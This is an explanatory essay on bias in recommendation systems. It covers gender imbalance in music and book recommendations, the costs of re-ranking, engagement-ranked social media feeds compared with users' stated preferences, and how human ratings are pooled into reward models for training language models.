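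The loop affected women more, drawing their profiles towards an average that mostly reflected men's tastes. Men's profiles moved slightly away from that average.

Lesota, Melchiorre and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems*, found a similar effect without simulating a loop. Most of the recommenders they tested on listening records from Last.fm, a site that logs what people play, intensified popularity bias for women listeners.

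### Where the first woman appears

Women are also a minority among professional musicians. An index published in August 2026 covers more than 500 labels, publishers, managers and booking agencies, and women make up 29.7% of the creators on their rosters, according to ArtistDirect's *Musics Gender Parity Index Reveals Women Hold Less Than 30% of Industry* (2026). Women's share of the artists newly signed by labels fell from 38.4% in 2023 to 34.3% in 2026 up to early July. At the very top of the market, however, two women, Ella Langley and Olivia Dean, had the two most-streamed songs in the United States in the first half of 2026, according to ArtistDirect's *Women Dominate Luminates 2026 Midyear Streaming and Radio Charts* (2026).

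Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021), in *Break the Loop*, began by interviewing nine musicians, two of them women, about what a fair recommender would do. The musicians strongly opposed steering listeners towards particular styles, but they all agreed that platforms should promote women's music. Several wanted equal numbers of men and women, and one suggested a gradual change, because listeners might otherwise "perceive it as something bad and leave the platform." The interviewers had brought up gender in follow-up questions, so the interviews are better evidence of what these musicians thought about the issue than of how much they were already thinking about it.

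The researchers then trained a standard collaborative filter on the Last.fm records of 112,291 people, limited to solo artists. Women accounted for 25.26% of past listening and 25.44% of recommendations, so by that measure the filter added no bias. But in each listener's recommendations, an average of 6.8 artists came before the first woman and only 0.6 before the first man. When the researchers recommended artists at random, the figures were 3.3 and 0.3.

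It is tempting to conclude that the program pushed women down everybody's list. If it had, though, the first man should have appeared sooner than in a random list, and he appeared later. A likelier explanation is that some listeners got lists made up mostly of men and others got lists with many women. In a random order where women are a share p of the artists, the average number of men ahead of the first woman is:

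(1 − p) / p

Suppose half of listeners get lists that are 45% women and the other half get lists that are 6% women. Women make up about 25% of recommendations overall, but the first woman appears after an average of 1.2 men in the first group's lists and 15.7 in the second's, or 8.4 across both groups. Sorting listeners this way could produce a gap as large as the real one even if the program never ranked a woman unfairly within a list. Half the audience would still see almost no women in their top ten.

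The very crude method of recommending the same most popular artists to everybody raised women's share to 32% and usually put a woman first. But it also reduced the number of different artists in people's top tens from 15,194 to 336, which would be a disaster for nearly every musician, including nearly every woman.

### Re-ranking in a simulated loop

Ferraro and colleagues tried a gentler remedy that left the model's predictions alone and reordered the list afterwards, much as Meta corrected its advert deliveries after predicting clicks. They moved every man down by a fixed number of places, λ. With λ at 7, a man in first place drops level with a woman in eighth.

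They simulated 20 rounds. In each one, every user played all ten recommended artists, and the researchers retrained the model on the result. Women's share of recommendations ended up almost 2 percentage points above their share of the original listening with λ at 7, and more than 6 points above it with λ at 20. The re-ranking program also made fewer changes as the rounds passed, because the retrained model was already recommending more women before re-ranking.

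That last result suggests that a platform might not have to keep correcting its lists as heavily as at the start. But the simulation assumed the change in listening, and its users could not skip songs. Utrecht University's *Music recommenders show a strong gender bias* reports Christine Bauer's own warning that the real test would be for streaming platforms to change their algorithms.

A follow-up, *It's Not You, It's Me* (Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer, 2024), addressed part of this problem by simulating four types of user. The first played every song, the second played each song with a probability of one half, the third gave up partway down the list, and the fourth did the same but was also 10% more likely to play men. The re-ranking method affected women's exposure much more than the type of user did. This strengthens the earlier result, though a 10% preference is mild, and the researchers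 say they want to test stronger ones.

The follow-up also found that exposure went to a smaller fraction of female artists than of male artists. FA\*IR, a method that fills each place with the best-scoring artist who won't leave women significantly below a target share, closed that gap but did little to raise women's total exposure. Moving men down the list raised that total the most. A platform that reports only the total could appear fair by promoting a few female stars.

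### Evidence from Spotify

The best data on real listeners come from a 2020 paper by Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer, two of whom worked at Spotify. *Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming* compared a month of streams that listeners chose themselves with streams that Spotify recommended. Women and mixed groups had 21.75% of the self-chosen streams and 23.55% of the recommended ones, so the recommendations were slightly more favourable to women than listeners' own choices were. The differences between genres were far larger: 95% of rap and hip-hop streams had only male performers, whereas about 40% of pop streams had a woman singing or in the group.

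iMusician, a music distributor's blog, passes on figures that point the other way. They put women at 19.7% of tracks played from Discover Weekly, Spotify's personalised playlist of new suggestions, which is 3.4 points lower than in self-chosen listening. Both could be right. The Spotify paper combined playlists made by algorithms with playlists made by human editors, who may have been deliberately including more women. Still, the blog is a second-hand source, and its figures shouldn't carry as much weight.

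Epps-Darling and colleagues also found that, among 200,000 paying subscribers in the United States, people who heard more women in their algorithmic playlists chose more women when they picked music themselves. In their 2024 paper, Ferraro and colleagues describe this as showing that recommending more women led listeners to choose more women. The Spotify study can't show that the recommendations caused those choices, because nobody changed the recommendations. A person who loves female singers will search for them, and a recommender that learns from her searches will offer her more. To separate the two explanations, a service would have to re-rank the lists of a random group of listeners and see what they chose later.

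### Catalogue, readers and recommendations

A gap between men and women in a list of recommended books could come from publishers, from readers or from the software. Ekstrand and Kluver (2018), in *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, measured all of these. Women wrote 22.7% of the books in the US Library of Congress whose author's gender was on record. The researchers then took reader data from Amazon, from the reading community BookCrossing, and from Goodreads, a social network for readers. For each dataset they sampled 1,000 people and produced 50 recommendations per person with four common methods. The table gives women's share at each stage:

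| | Amazon | BookCrossing | Goodreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different books in the data | 30.6% | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| All ratings and other recorded choices | 38.9% | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| Average reader's history | 39.4% | 41.0% | 44.8% |
| Recommendations, lowest to highest method | 36.5–40.1% | 39.3–45.4% | 42.2–49.1% |

Most of the imbalance was already in the catalogue. Readers chose books by women more often than they would have by picking at random, and the recommendations stayed fairly close to readers' histories. However, the researchers could identify the author's gender for only 29% of the Amazon books and 35% of the Goodreads ones, and they don't know whether men or women wrote more of the rest.

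Averages also hide how much readers differ. Some read almost only male authors and others almost only female authors, and methods that learned from which books people had picked up generally reproduced these leanings in their recommendations. Methods that learned from star ratings did so less, and would recommend more men than women to someone who had read both equally. One of these rating-based methods hardly personalised its recommendations, giving 1,000 BookCrossing readers only 69 different books in total, and the researchers left it out of the rest of their analysis.

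The choice of algorithm matters, but for books it doesn't seem to be the main cause of women's under-representation. The same may be true of music, where women's share of Last.fm recommendations almost exactly matched their share of listening.

### Language models as recommenders

Language models are trained on text about books and artists that few users have tried, so they could help under-represented creators get recommended. The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf models often show weaker popularity bias than traditional recommenders, but can also amplify existing biases, including stereotypes from their training text.

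Results from other recent tests are less encouraging. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) concludes from the models' errors that popularity bias persists. *RRCM* (2026) describes a recommender whose language model can look up both item descriptions and other users' histories. On Goodreads data, it improved recommendations for both popular and obscure books, but it did better with the most popular fifth than with the least popular fifth. Its designers attribute this gap to the richer records that popular books have, so a language model that uses these records also takes on some of their bias.

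Tests on scientific papers hint at how these models treat creators. *Who Gets Recommended?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that models asked to suggest literature tended to favour papers that already had many citations. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) changed only the apparent gender of the papers' authors. GPT-4o favoured men in every field. Two Claude models favoured whichever gender was in the majority among the candidates, which would also favour men in a catalogue where women are under a third of the creators. These models are now old, and nobody has shown that their successors behave the same way with music or novels.

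Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, had three language models write short descriptions of the musical tastes of 64 Deezer employees, based on what each had played. The employees rated how well the descriptions fitted them, with some descriptions of other people mixed in as a check. Mainstream taste made no clear difference to the ratings. Descriptions based on more rap scored lower with all three models, even after the researchers allowed for each person's usual genres, age and breadth of taste, while those based on more metal scored higher. The staff of one streaming company are an unusual sample, and the study tested descriptions rather than songs. But if a service chose music from such descriptions, rap fans and the artists they might have discovered would be at a disadvantage.

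### What re-ranking costs

Moving artists up or down a list makes it match the model's predictions less closely. Researchers estimate the loss of accuracy by hiding some of each person's past choices, then checking how near the top of the list the hidden items appear. In the music simulation, moving male artists down by 5 places reduced accuracy by an average of 2.2%. The loss was 4.9% for 7 places, 6.7% for 10 and 15.0% for 20.

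Ekstrand and Kluver used a more careful method, filling each place in the list with the highest-ranked remaining book that wouldn't move the list further from the desired balance. They measured accuracy as one divided by the position of a hidden book, so the score drops from 0.25 to 0.20 if the book slips from fourth to fifth place. For the methods that learned from readers' recorded choices, aiming for equal numbers of male and female authors reduced accuracy by 1.7% to 8.0%. Matching each reader's own past balance reduced it by at most 4.2%, and in one case accuracy rose very slightly.

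These losses are small and may be overestimated, because the tests count a recommendation as correct only if the person had already chosen it. A promoted singer whom the listener would have loved but had never come across counts as a mistake. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) treats this kind of testing as biased towards popular items and tries to correct the bias by having language models judge the choices that nobody recorded. Lesota and colleagues also found that algorithms with less popularity bias weren't necessarily less accurate, even by the usual tests.

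### Whose taste, and whose target?

Many people would object to re-ranking even if it had no practical drawbacks. They would argue that a listener uses a music service to hear something she will enjoy, not to reform the record industry, and that if she prefers male singers, that is her business. The musicians in the interviews took this view about genre, and it isn't obvious why gender should be different. Ekstrand and Kluver partly agree, noting that a book irrelevant to the reader is a bad recommendation whoever wrote it.

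The usual objection to treating a listening log as a measure of a listener's taste is that it records only her reactions to the songs she came across, and a service, a radio station or a record label chose most of those. *Recommender Systems* calls the system that collected the data a major source of bias in it. The objection is strong for obscure artists, about whom the log contains almost nothing. It is a weaker argument for recommending equal numbers of men and women, because measuring her taste properly might show that she does prefer music by men.

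Exploration would help to settle the matter, and it is less risky here than in hiring or medicine, since the worst outcome for a listener is a few minutes of music she dislikes. Re-ranking can be a form of exploration. If a service moves some female artists up the list and people skip their songs, the service gains evidence that its log previously lacked. If it then ignored the skips and kept promoting the same songs, it would be much harder to claim that it was serving its listeners.

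Somebody also has to choose the target. The table shows how many books by women two readers would get in a list of ten under three standards, using the Library of Congress figure for the catalogue:

| Standard | Reader whose history is 10% women | Reader whose history is 70% women |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 5 | 5 |
| The catalogue's share | 2 | 2 |
| The reader's own share | 1 | 7 |

Matching the catalogue's share of books by women would give the average Goodreads reader only about half as many as she reads now. Equal numbers would take two women's books away from the second reader. Matching each reader's own share loses the least accuracy and interferes least with her choices, but it also preserves whatever led the first reader to nine men in every ten books. If the aim is to give unfamiliar authors a chance, this standard recommends them least often to the readers who know them least.

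Researchers mostly don't say what the right gender distribution would be. Ekstrand and Kluver take no position, and the 2024 music simulation used a target of 50% because its calculations needed one, without claiming that this was the right share. Listeners are also unlikely to demand a particular share. *Recommender systems, representativeness, and online music* (2025), a study of Italian listeners, found that few were aware of gender disparities in what services recommend to them.

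In practice, the platforms decide which creators to promote. Since 2021, Spotify has run a programme called Equal to make women in music more visible (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *Spotify holt für 5. Geburtstag von "Equal" badmómzjay an Bord*). In August 2026, it announced that it would leave profiles it classes as AI personas out of all recommendations by default, though people could still search for them. Geudens (2026), in *Music platforms are betting on human slop*, complains that this "protects a production class instead of listener taste." Spotify evidently doesn't think past listening alone should determine who gets an audience.

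## Social media feeds that treat clicks as preferences

Much of what social media companies record about their users takes only a second or two, such as a like, a tap on a headline or a pause while scrolling. These reactions may be weaker evidence of what someone wants than listening to a whole song, but feeds like X's rank posts by how likely each user is to react in these ways. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) point out in *Automating Automaticity* that such systems largely share the often unstated assumption that "what people choose is what they want".

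Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from people's choices, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) explain in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that economists have usually trusted revealed preferences more because survey answers may not predict behaviour and can depend on what people think the researcher hopes to hear. Companies can also collect clicks from all their users continuously, without interrupting them.

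Psychologists object that people often choose differently when they act fast than when they stop to think. Impulses and stereotypes influence quick choices more, so a log of clicks may contain many things that users would not have picked on reflection.

### The inversion problem

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) imagine a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The pantry never runs out of milk, but the owner also has a weakness for Doritos, which he used to control by keeping only a few small bags in the house. As he eats them, the pantry orders larger bags, then more of them. He ends up eating far more than he wants to, even though the pantry's forecasts of what he will eat may be accurate throughout.

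They call this an inversion problem. The designer has data only on behaviour and must infer a mental state from it. A submarine crew similarly uses sonar to infer distance from the time a sound takes to bounce back. The crew can do this because physicists know how fast sound travels through water of a given temperature, pressure and salinity. Without that knowledge, more echoes would not help. Likewise, more clicks improve predictions of clicks, but inferring preferences from them requires a theory of what leads people to click.

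The same difficulty affects software that learns from experts. Some studies suggest that radiologists make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A program trained on their diagnoses also learns from the ones they made when tired, and Kleinberg and colleagues know of no developer who corrects for this.

Kleinberg and colleagues concede that no test can measure what a person truly wants. They use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they deliberated more. They also accept that when people have had plenty of practice in a predictable setting, their quick choices are often good and sometimes better than deliberate ones. A platform therefore can't solve the problem by ignoring everything its users do quickly.

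### A model of hurried clicks

Agan and colleagues wrote down a formula for one particular gap between clicks and preferences, the tendency to favour people of one's own group:

chance of a click = 1 / (1 + e^(−u(1 − b × g)))

Here u is the value of the post to the user, and g is 0 if someone in the user's own group wrote it and 1 if an outsider did. The strength of the bias is b, which is larger when people act fast. The S-shaped function around these terms, called the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. The results for a post worth 1 and a post worth −1 are:

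| Value of the post | Own-group post | Out-group post, b = 0.1 | Out-group post, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| u = −1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

The first row shows the intended effect. The user values the posts equally, but a program that ranks them by clicks puts the own-group post first. The gap is wider if the clicks were hurried.

In the second row the bias is reversed, because shrinking a negative number brings it closer to zero. The formula works as intended only when u is positive, which requires a click chance above one half, and hardly any post on a real feed reaches that. Replacing u(1 − b × g) with u − b × g fixes this by subtracting the same amount from every out-group post's value, and it does not affect the rest of the argument.

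Agan and colleagues also argue that ranking can enlarge a small bias. A program has to predict how a user will react to a new post from the features it can observe. Suppose own-group posts have a click rate one percentage point higher on average. Click rates also vary with features the program can observe, such as length and topic, by a standard deviation of 1 point, and with features it can't observe, such as whether a joke is funny, by a standard deviation of 5 points. If these variations follow a bell curve, a random own-group post has a higher true click rate than a random out-group post about 55% of the time, but the program ranks the own-group post higher 76% of the time. The one-point bias is the same in both cases, but it is larger relative to the variation in predicted click rates than to the variation in true ones.

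### Rushed and unrushed film choices

To test the model, Agan and colleagues asked people to choose four films from a list of 42, each recommended by a named stranger. They picked names that suggest a particular race and sex and assigned them to the films at random, so the quality of the films could not explain a preference for certain names. They gave some subjects five minutes, told them this was not much time, and showed them a clock counting down in milliseconds. They gave the others 15 minutes and told them this was plenty.

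The researchers ran the experiment first with 981 Americans of various backgrounds and then with 753 white men. They used the choices to train programs that ranked the films for other subjects:

| Subjects | Extra chance of choosing an own-group recommender's film | Own-group advantage in the program's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 981 Americans, unrushed | 1.4 points | about 1 place |
| 981 Americans, rushed | 3.1 points | 2.7 places |
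| 753 white men, unrushed | 0.8 points | 1.9 places |
| 753 white men, rushed | 0.5 points | 3.3 places |

People in the mixed sample chose about 18% of the films that outsiders recommended, so an extra 3.1 points is a sizeable difference. It was also the only one of the four gaps in human choices to reach statistical significance. The white men showed no clear favouritism at either speed, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect of about two points, so this version neither confirms nor refutes the earlier result.

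The rankings showed a clear own-group advantage in every row. Agan and colleagues interpret the white men's results as evidence that a program can reveal and magnify a bias too small to detect in the choices. That may be right, but each program learned from only about 1,000 choices, so it will also have learned some chance patterns. Among the white men, rushing was associated with slightly less favouritism in the choices but more in the ranking, which is hard to explain if the program was only enlarging the average bias. A person whose recommendation drops three places is affected in the same way whether the cause was prejudice or chance.

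### Two Facebook rankings compared

The researchers then looked for the same pattern on Facebook. News Feed ranks posts by a user's friends, and People You May Know suggests new friends. Users in a 300-person survey reported thinking harder about friend suggestions than about posts on all nine measures of deliberation. If hurried behaviour is the problem, News Feed should be the more biased of the two.

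In the United States, 662 users shared their screens over Zoom. Interviewers noted the order of the first 60 posts and the apparent race of each person who had posted, while the users rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to see each post. Of these users, 436 also went through their friend suggestions. A parallel audit in India covered 200 users and compared Hindus with Muslims. The table shows how much higher Facebook ranked people from the user's own group once the researchers had allowed for the user's ratings:

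| | News Feed | People You May Know |
|---|---|---|
| United States, by race | 1.19 places | No detectable difference |
| India, by religion | 1.11 places | About 0.2 places, not distinguishable from zero |

One place in 60 is a small shift, but the users' own wishes didn't move posts very far either. In the American data, own-group posts in the least-wanted quarter ranked about as high as out-group posts in the next quarter up, although users rated posts from the two groups almost equally.

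For 104 of the Americans, the interviewers also recorded the last ten posts they had reacted to. Own-group posts made up 44.7% of the ten posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten Facebook showed them and 59.9% of the ten they had reacted to. Agan and colleagues call this a "double penalty" because the ranking moves outsiders' posts down and users then pass over more of those they do see. Similarly, people in a further film experiment made more biased choices from a list ranked by a biased program than from one in random order.

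Agan and colleagues say the comparison between the two Facebook systems is only suggestive, because the systems differ in many ways besides how hard people think, and outsiders can't inspect either. Users also rated posts by how much they wanted to see them, but rated suggested friends by how familiar they were, which is not the same as wanting to be friends. The estimate for friend suggestions in India is also too imprecise to rule out an advantage of up to 0.84 places.

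The users probably weren't hiding a preference for their own group. When the researchers asked 50 of them what the study was about, none mentioned race. Faking equal ratings would also have required users to keep a running tally over dozens of posts. However, this evidence doesn't rule out the possibility that users don't know their own tastes.

### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

Milli and colleagues ran a similar test on Twitter (now X) in February 2023, with political parties as the groups. For each of 806 users, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and the researchers fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about these tweets in a mixed order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

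The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of spread. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| | Twitter's ranking compared with latest-first order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other side in political tweets | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
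| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, so clicks were some evidence of preference. The ranking failed on political tweets, favouring angry ones that people said they would rather not see. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with the latest-first order, which someone who believes in revealed preference would count as approval.

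Comparison with the latest-first feed holds constant whom people follow, so users' choice to follow angry people can't explain why one feed shows them more angry tweets than the other. The ratings also test whether users wanted the angrier tweets from those accounts.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked by stated preference, showing each user the ten tweets they most wanted out of the roughly 20 available. This feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness. Nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's ranking.

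Agan and colleagues' results imply that ranking by stated preference would show people more posts from outside their own race or religion. In politics, it seems to show them fewer posts from outside their own party. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own party may be a considered preference as well as a reflex. That is plausible, since a user may be dismayed to learn that she passes over her Black friends' posts, but few partisans are embarrassed to prefer their own side.

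But the pool held only 20 tweets, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked about half of them. Users might have welcomed civil posts from opponents if there had been any. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by putting the less hostile one first, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) is also more reassuring. Feeds that young adults arranged for themselves resembled an engagement-maximising feed even less than randomly ordered ones did, but they didn't cut down on views from across the political divide. About 30% of the people interviewed were independents, which may partly explain this result.

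### Replies to posts that people dislike

Newer work on X suggests that replies are particularly misleading as signs of what users prefer. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as caring, tradition and independence. They had a language model label the values expressed in the posts available to each user, then checked which posts X moved up the feed. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

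The accounts people followed matched their stated values fairly well (a correlation of 0.30), but the values in the posts that X promoted correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), whose correlation was slightly positive in a repeat of the study.

Likes and reposts correlated with people's values (0.22 to 0.41), but replies barely did (0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats), presumably because people often reply to argue. Replies made up less than 7% of the reactions recorded, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which users argue with posts they dislike, and the ranking counts those replies as interest and shows them more such posts.

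They haven't tested that loop directly, and the data on personal reactions came from only 149 people. People may also want to see some posts that offend their values. Someone who cares about refugees may want to know what people who oppose them are saying, and may think answering them is worth her time. But X's engineers chose how much weight to give replies, and they can't tell from a reply alone whether she was glad to have seen the post.

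Feeds can also change the preferences they are supposed to follow. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) summarises an experiment that randomly assigned active X users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching from chronological to algorithmic increased engagement and shifted political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, possibly because people keep following accounts they found through the algorithm. Milli and colleagues had identified this as a weakness of any comparison with a chronological feed. Whatever the reason, a platform would not recover users' earlier preferences by turning off its algorithm and watching what they clicked.

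### Surveys inside the ranking formula

When clicks are a poor guide to what users prefer, a platform can ask them. Agan and colleagues propose surveying a small sample of users about some posts to learn which kinds get more clicks than people's answers warrant. The platform can then account for this when inferring preferences from clicks, and correct the ranking for everybody.

A platform could also compare a hasty reaction with a more careful one. Suppose users favour posts from their own group by 6 percentage points when they like posts and by 4 points when they comment, and that liking rates 3 and commenting 2 on a scale of automaticity. A straight line through those points would reach zero bias at zero automaticity, where choices are fully deliberate. But if the line levels off before then, some bias would remain even in those choices, and an engineer who removed all of it would be overruling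 a preference that people hold on reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues say that a platform can't determine the line's shape from its data beyond the behaviours it records.

People click on the top search results even when better ones are further down. Eye-tracking studies let engineers estimate this effect and improve their rankings, which is an encouraging precedent for social media feeds, where the effect is also large. *Paper Skygest* (2026) reports that users of a Bluesky feed of academic papers were four times as likely to like a post that appeared first as one that never rose above fifth place.

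Facebook now uses surveys to help rank its short videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly selected viewers how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. Viewers confirmed only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's earlier rules had identified as true interests. Meta raised that figure to 63.2% with a small model trained on the survey answers, which also used existing predictions of likes and viewing time. It then gave a modest boost to videos with high predicted interest and demoted those with low predicted interest. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and engagement rose by 5.2%.

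Meta had predictable reasons to keep a change that pleased users and kept them watching. It would be more revealing to know what happens to a change that pleases users but reduces viewing time. Milli and colleagues see such a loss of viewing time as the main commercial obstacle to ranking by stated preference.

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared three survey questions at Meta by how well the answers predicted whether someone would return the next day. "Was this video worth your time?" did not improve the predictions, and neither did a question about interests. Asking how likely people were to return for more posts like this one raised accuracy from 78% to 83%. When the team used that question in a platform's ranking for 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%.

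Showing people fewer unwanted videos is a real gain. But a company that chooses its survey question by how well the answers predict return visits is asking people what they will do, and may learn little about whether they are glad they did it. Someone could truthfully say he is very likely to eat more Doritos, for example, even if he regrets eating them.

### Are survey answers any better?

Defenders of clicks can fairly reply that surveys are biased too. People give answers that make them look good, get bored, or skip the question. Those who answer may also differ from those who don't. Bakhshi and colleagues gave extra weight to the kinds of user who seldom responded, but weighting corrects only for differences the company has recorded. Milli and colleagues could not rule out that participants tired of answering questions about 20 tweets, and their sample was younger and more Democratic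 than Twitter's overall user base.

Still, there is now some direct evidence that people know what they will like. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), a study of the film-rating site MovieLens, found that members predicted their own ratings better than recommender systems did. Most of the films they rated were among the hundred the site had ranked highest for them, and within that group the site's predictions barely separated the films they would like from the rest. But most requests for a prediction went unanswered, and the most confident members were slightly too optimistic. Part of the members' advantage in ranking films also disappeared when the recommenders had the latest ratings.

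How a platform asks users what they want seems to matter as much as whether it asks. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people who described what they wanted in an interview preferred the resulting feed 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time. People who set up their feeds with structured controls were split almost evenly between their own feed and the baseline. A user who ignores a settings menu may have preferences that the menu doesn't let her express well.

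Neither clicks nor surveys can capture a taste that someone has not yet had the chance to develop. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats this as a matter of what people get to try. Someone who always meets two things together can't learn from experience which of them she values. A user who has only ever seen politics mixed with outrage might wrongly say in a survey that she dislikes politics.

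### The charge of paternalism

A platform that discounts clicks seems to claim that it knows its users' minds better than they do. In its summary of the Agan study, the Becker Friedman Institute imagines someone at a breakfast buffet who grabs a doughnut automatically but would choose a banana on reflection, and infers that the banana is the true preference. A person who likes doughnuts could reasonably dispute that inference. People's considered answers include ambitions they don't much want to live up to, so nobody might use a feed built entirely from those answers.

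This objection is weaker when the correction is based on the user's own answers. Ranking by clicks already favours her impulses over her considered judgement, which usually suits the advertisers. Letting her decide which should count would be less presumptuous than choosing either one for her.

The objection is stronger when someone else decides what is good for people to see. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed what 9,386 consenting users saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. Their five alternative rankings promoted content such as compassionate posts, credible news, and posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. On average, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, or about two and a half years of growth at its long-term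 rate. Time on Facebook and Reddit fell by less than half a minute a day, while time on X rose by about a third of a minute.

Users also reported very slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the versions that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes. These rankings therefore have to be defended on the grounds that a less hostile public is worth a slightly less pleasant feed, which is an argument about what people owe one another, and not on the grounds that they reflect users' wishes more accurately. A platform that shows partisans more of the other side than they ask for may be right to do so, but it needs the same kind of argument rather than a claim about their real preferences.

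*Algorithms As a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a possible way out of the dilemma. Deferring to people's choices leaves their mistakes uncorrected, and steering everyone towards the same behaviour ignores how much people differ. The proposed algorithms would instead act as thought partners, helping each person reach the choice they would make on their most considered judgement with all the information available. The pantry's owner might welcome being asked whether he wants the large bags, but he would have to rely on the company that wrote the question having no stake in his answer.

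## Human ratings used to train language models

The language models behind chatbots also learn from records of people's choices, but few of the chatbots' users made those choices. In the first stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The developer then pays people, called raters, to compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and trains the model to write answers like the ones they picked. This second stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

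### How ratings become an objective

Suppose a user asks whether to lend money to her brother. Answer A tells her to get the terms in writing, and answer B tells her to trust him. Of 1,000 raters, 700 prefer A and 300 prefer B. The developer uses comparisons like this to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score. The standard method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, assumes that a rater's choice depends on the difference between the two scores:

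chance of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

This is the logistic function from the model of hurried clicks. Equal scores give a chance of 50%, and the chance rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that best reproduce the raters' choices, which here means a chance of 70%:

score of A − score of B = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

The developer then trains the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give a formula for the result that this training approximates:

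new chance of an answer ∝ old chance × e^(β × score)

β sets how much weight the score gets relative to the penalty. Suppose the model gave A and B equally often before this training, and ignore all other answers. With β at 1, it now gives A 70% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred A. With β at 5, it gives A 98.6% of the time. The formula doesn't refer to the person asking, so the 30% of people who would prefer B get A as often as everyone else.

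Different kinds of disagreement can also produce the same score difference. Perhaps 300 of the 1,000 raters firmly believe that relatives should trust each other, or perhaps all 1,000 find the answers about equally good and each would pick A seven times out of ten. Both cases give 0.85, although only the first contains a minority with a different view. A rater who slightly prefers A also counts as much as one who finds it offensive.

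Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation. It uses the same logistic function, and pooling the raters has the same effect.

### Who the raters were

In *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues complained of a "tyranny of the crowdworker". Developers typically relied on fewer than 100 raters, most of them in the United States. Five contractors supplied half the ratings for one OpenAI project, and about 20 workers supplied 80% of the ratings for an Anthropic dataset. Many projects also gave raters detailed guidelines on what counted as a good answer, so they weren't free to rely only on their own judgement.

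At that time, researchers commonly looked for the effects by putting questions from opinion surveys to finished models. Kirk and colleagues cite a finding that more training on human feedback made a model's answers more polarised on gun rights and immigration, and made them lean liberal. But questioning a finished model can't show whether an opinion came from the raters, their guidelines or the text used in pretraining.

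*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links ratings of language models' answers to the people who gave them. It covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, including samples meant to represent the US and British populations. The participants described themselves and the behaviour they wanted from a language model. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models on subjects of their choice, often controversial ones, and scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

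The models' rankings depended on who rated them. One of Google's models dropped four places when the researchers counted only Americans' ratings, and one from the French company Mistral rose seven places among Africans. No model came close to pleasing everybody. Americans chose the best-liked model only 45% of the time when they saw it beside three others picked at random.

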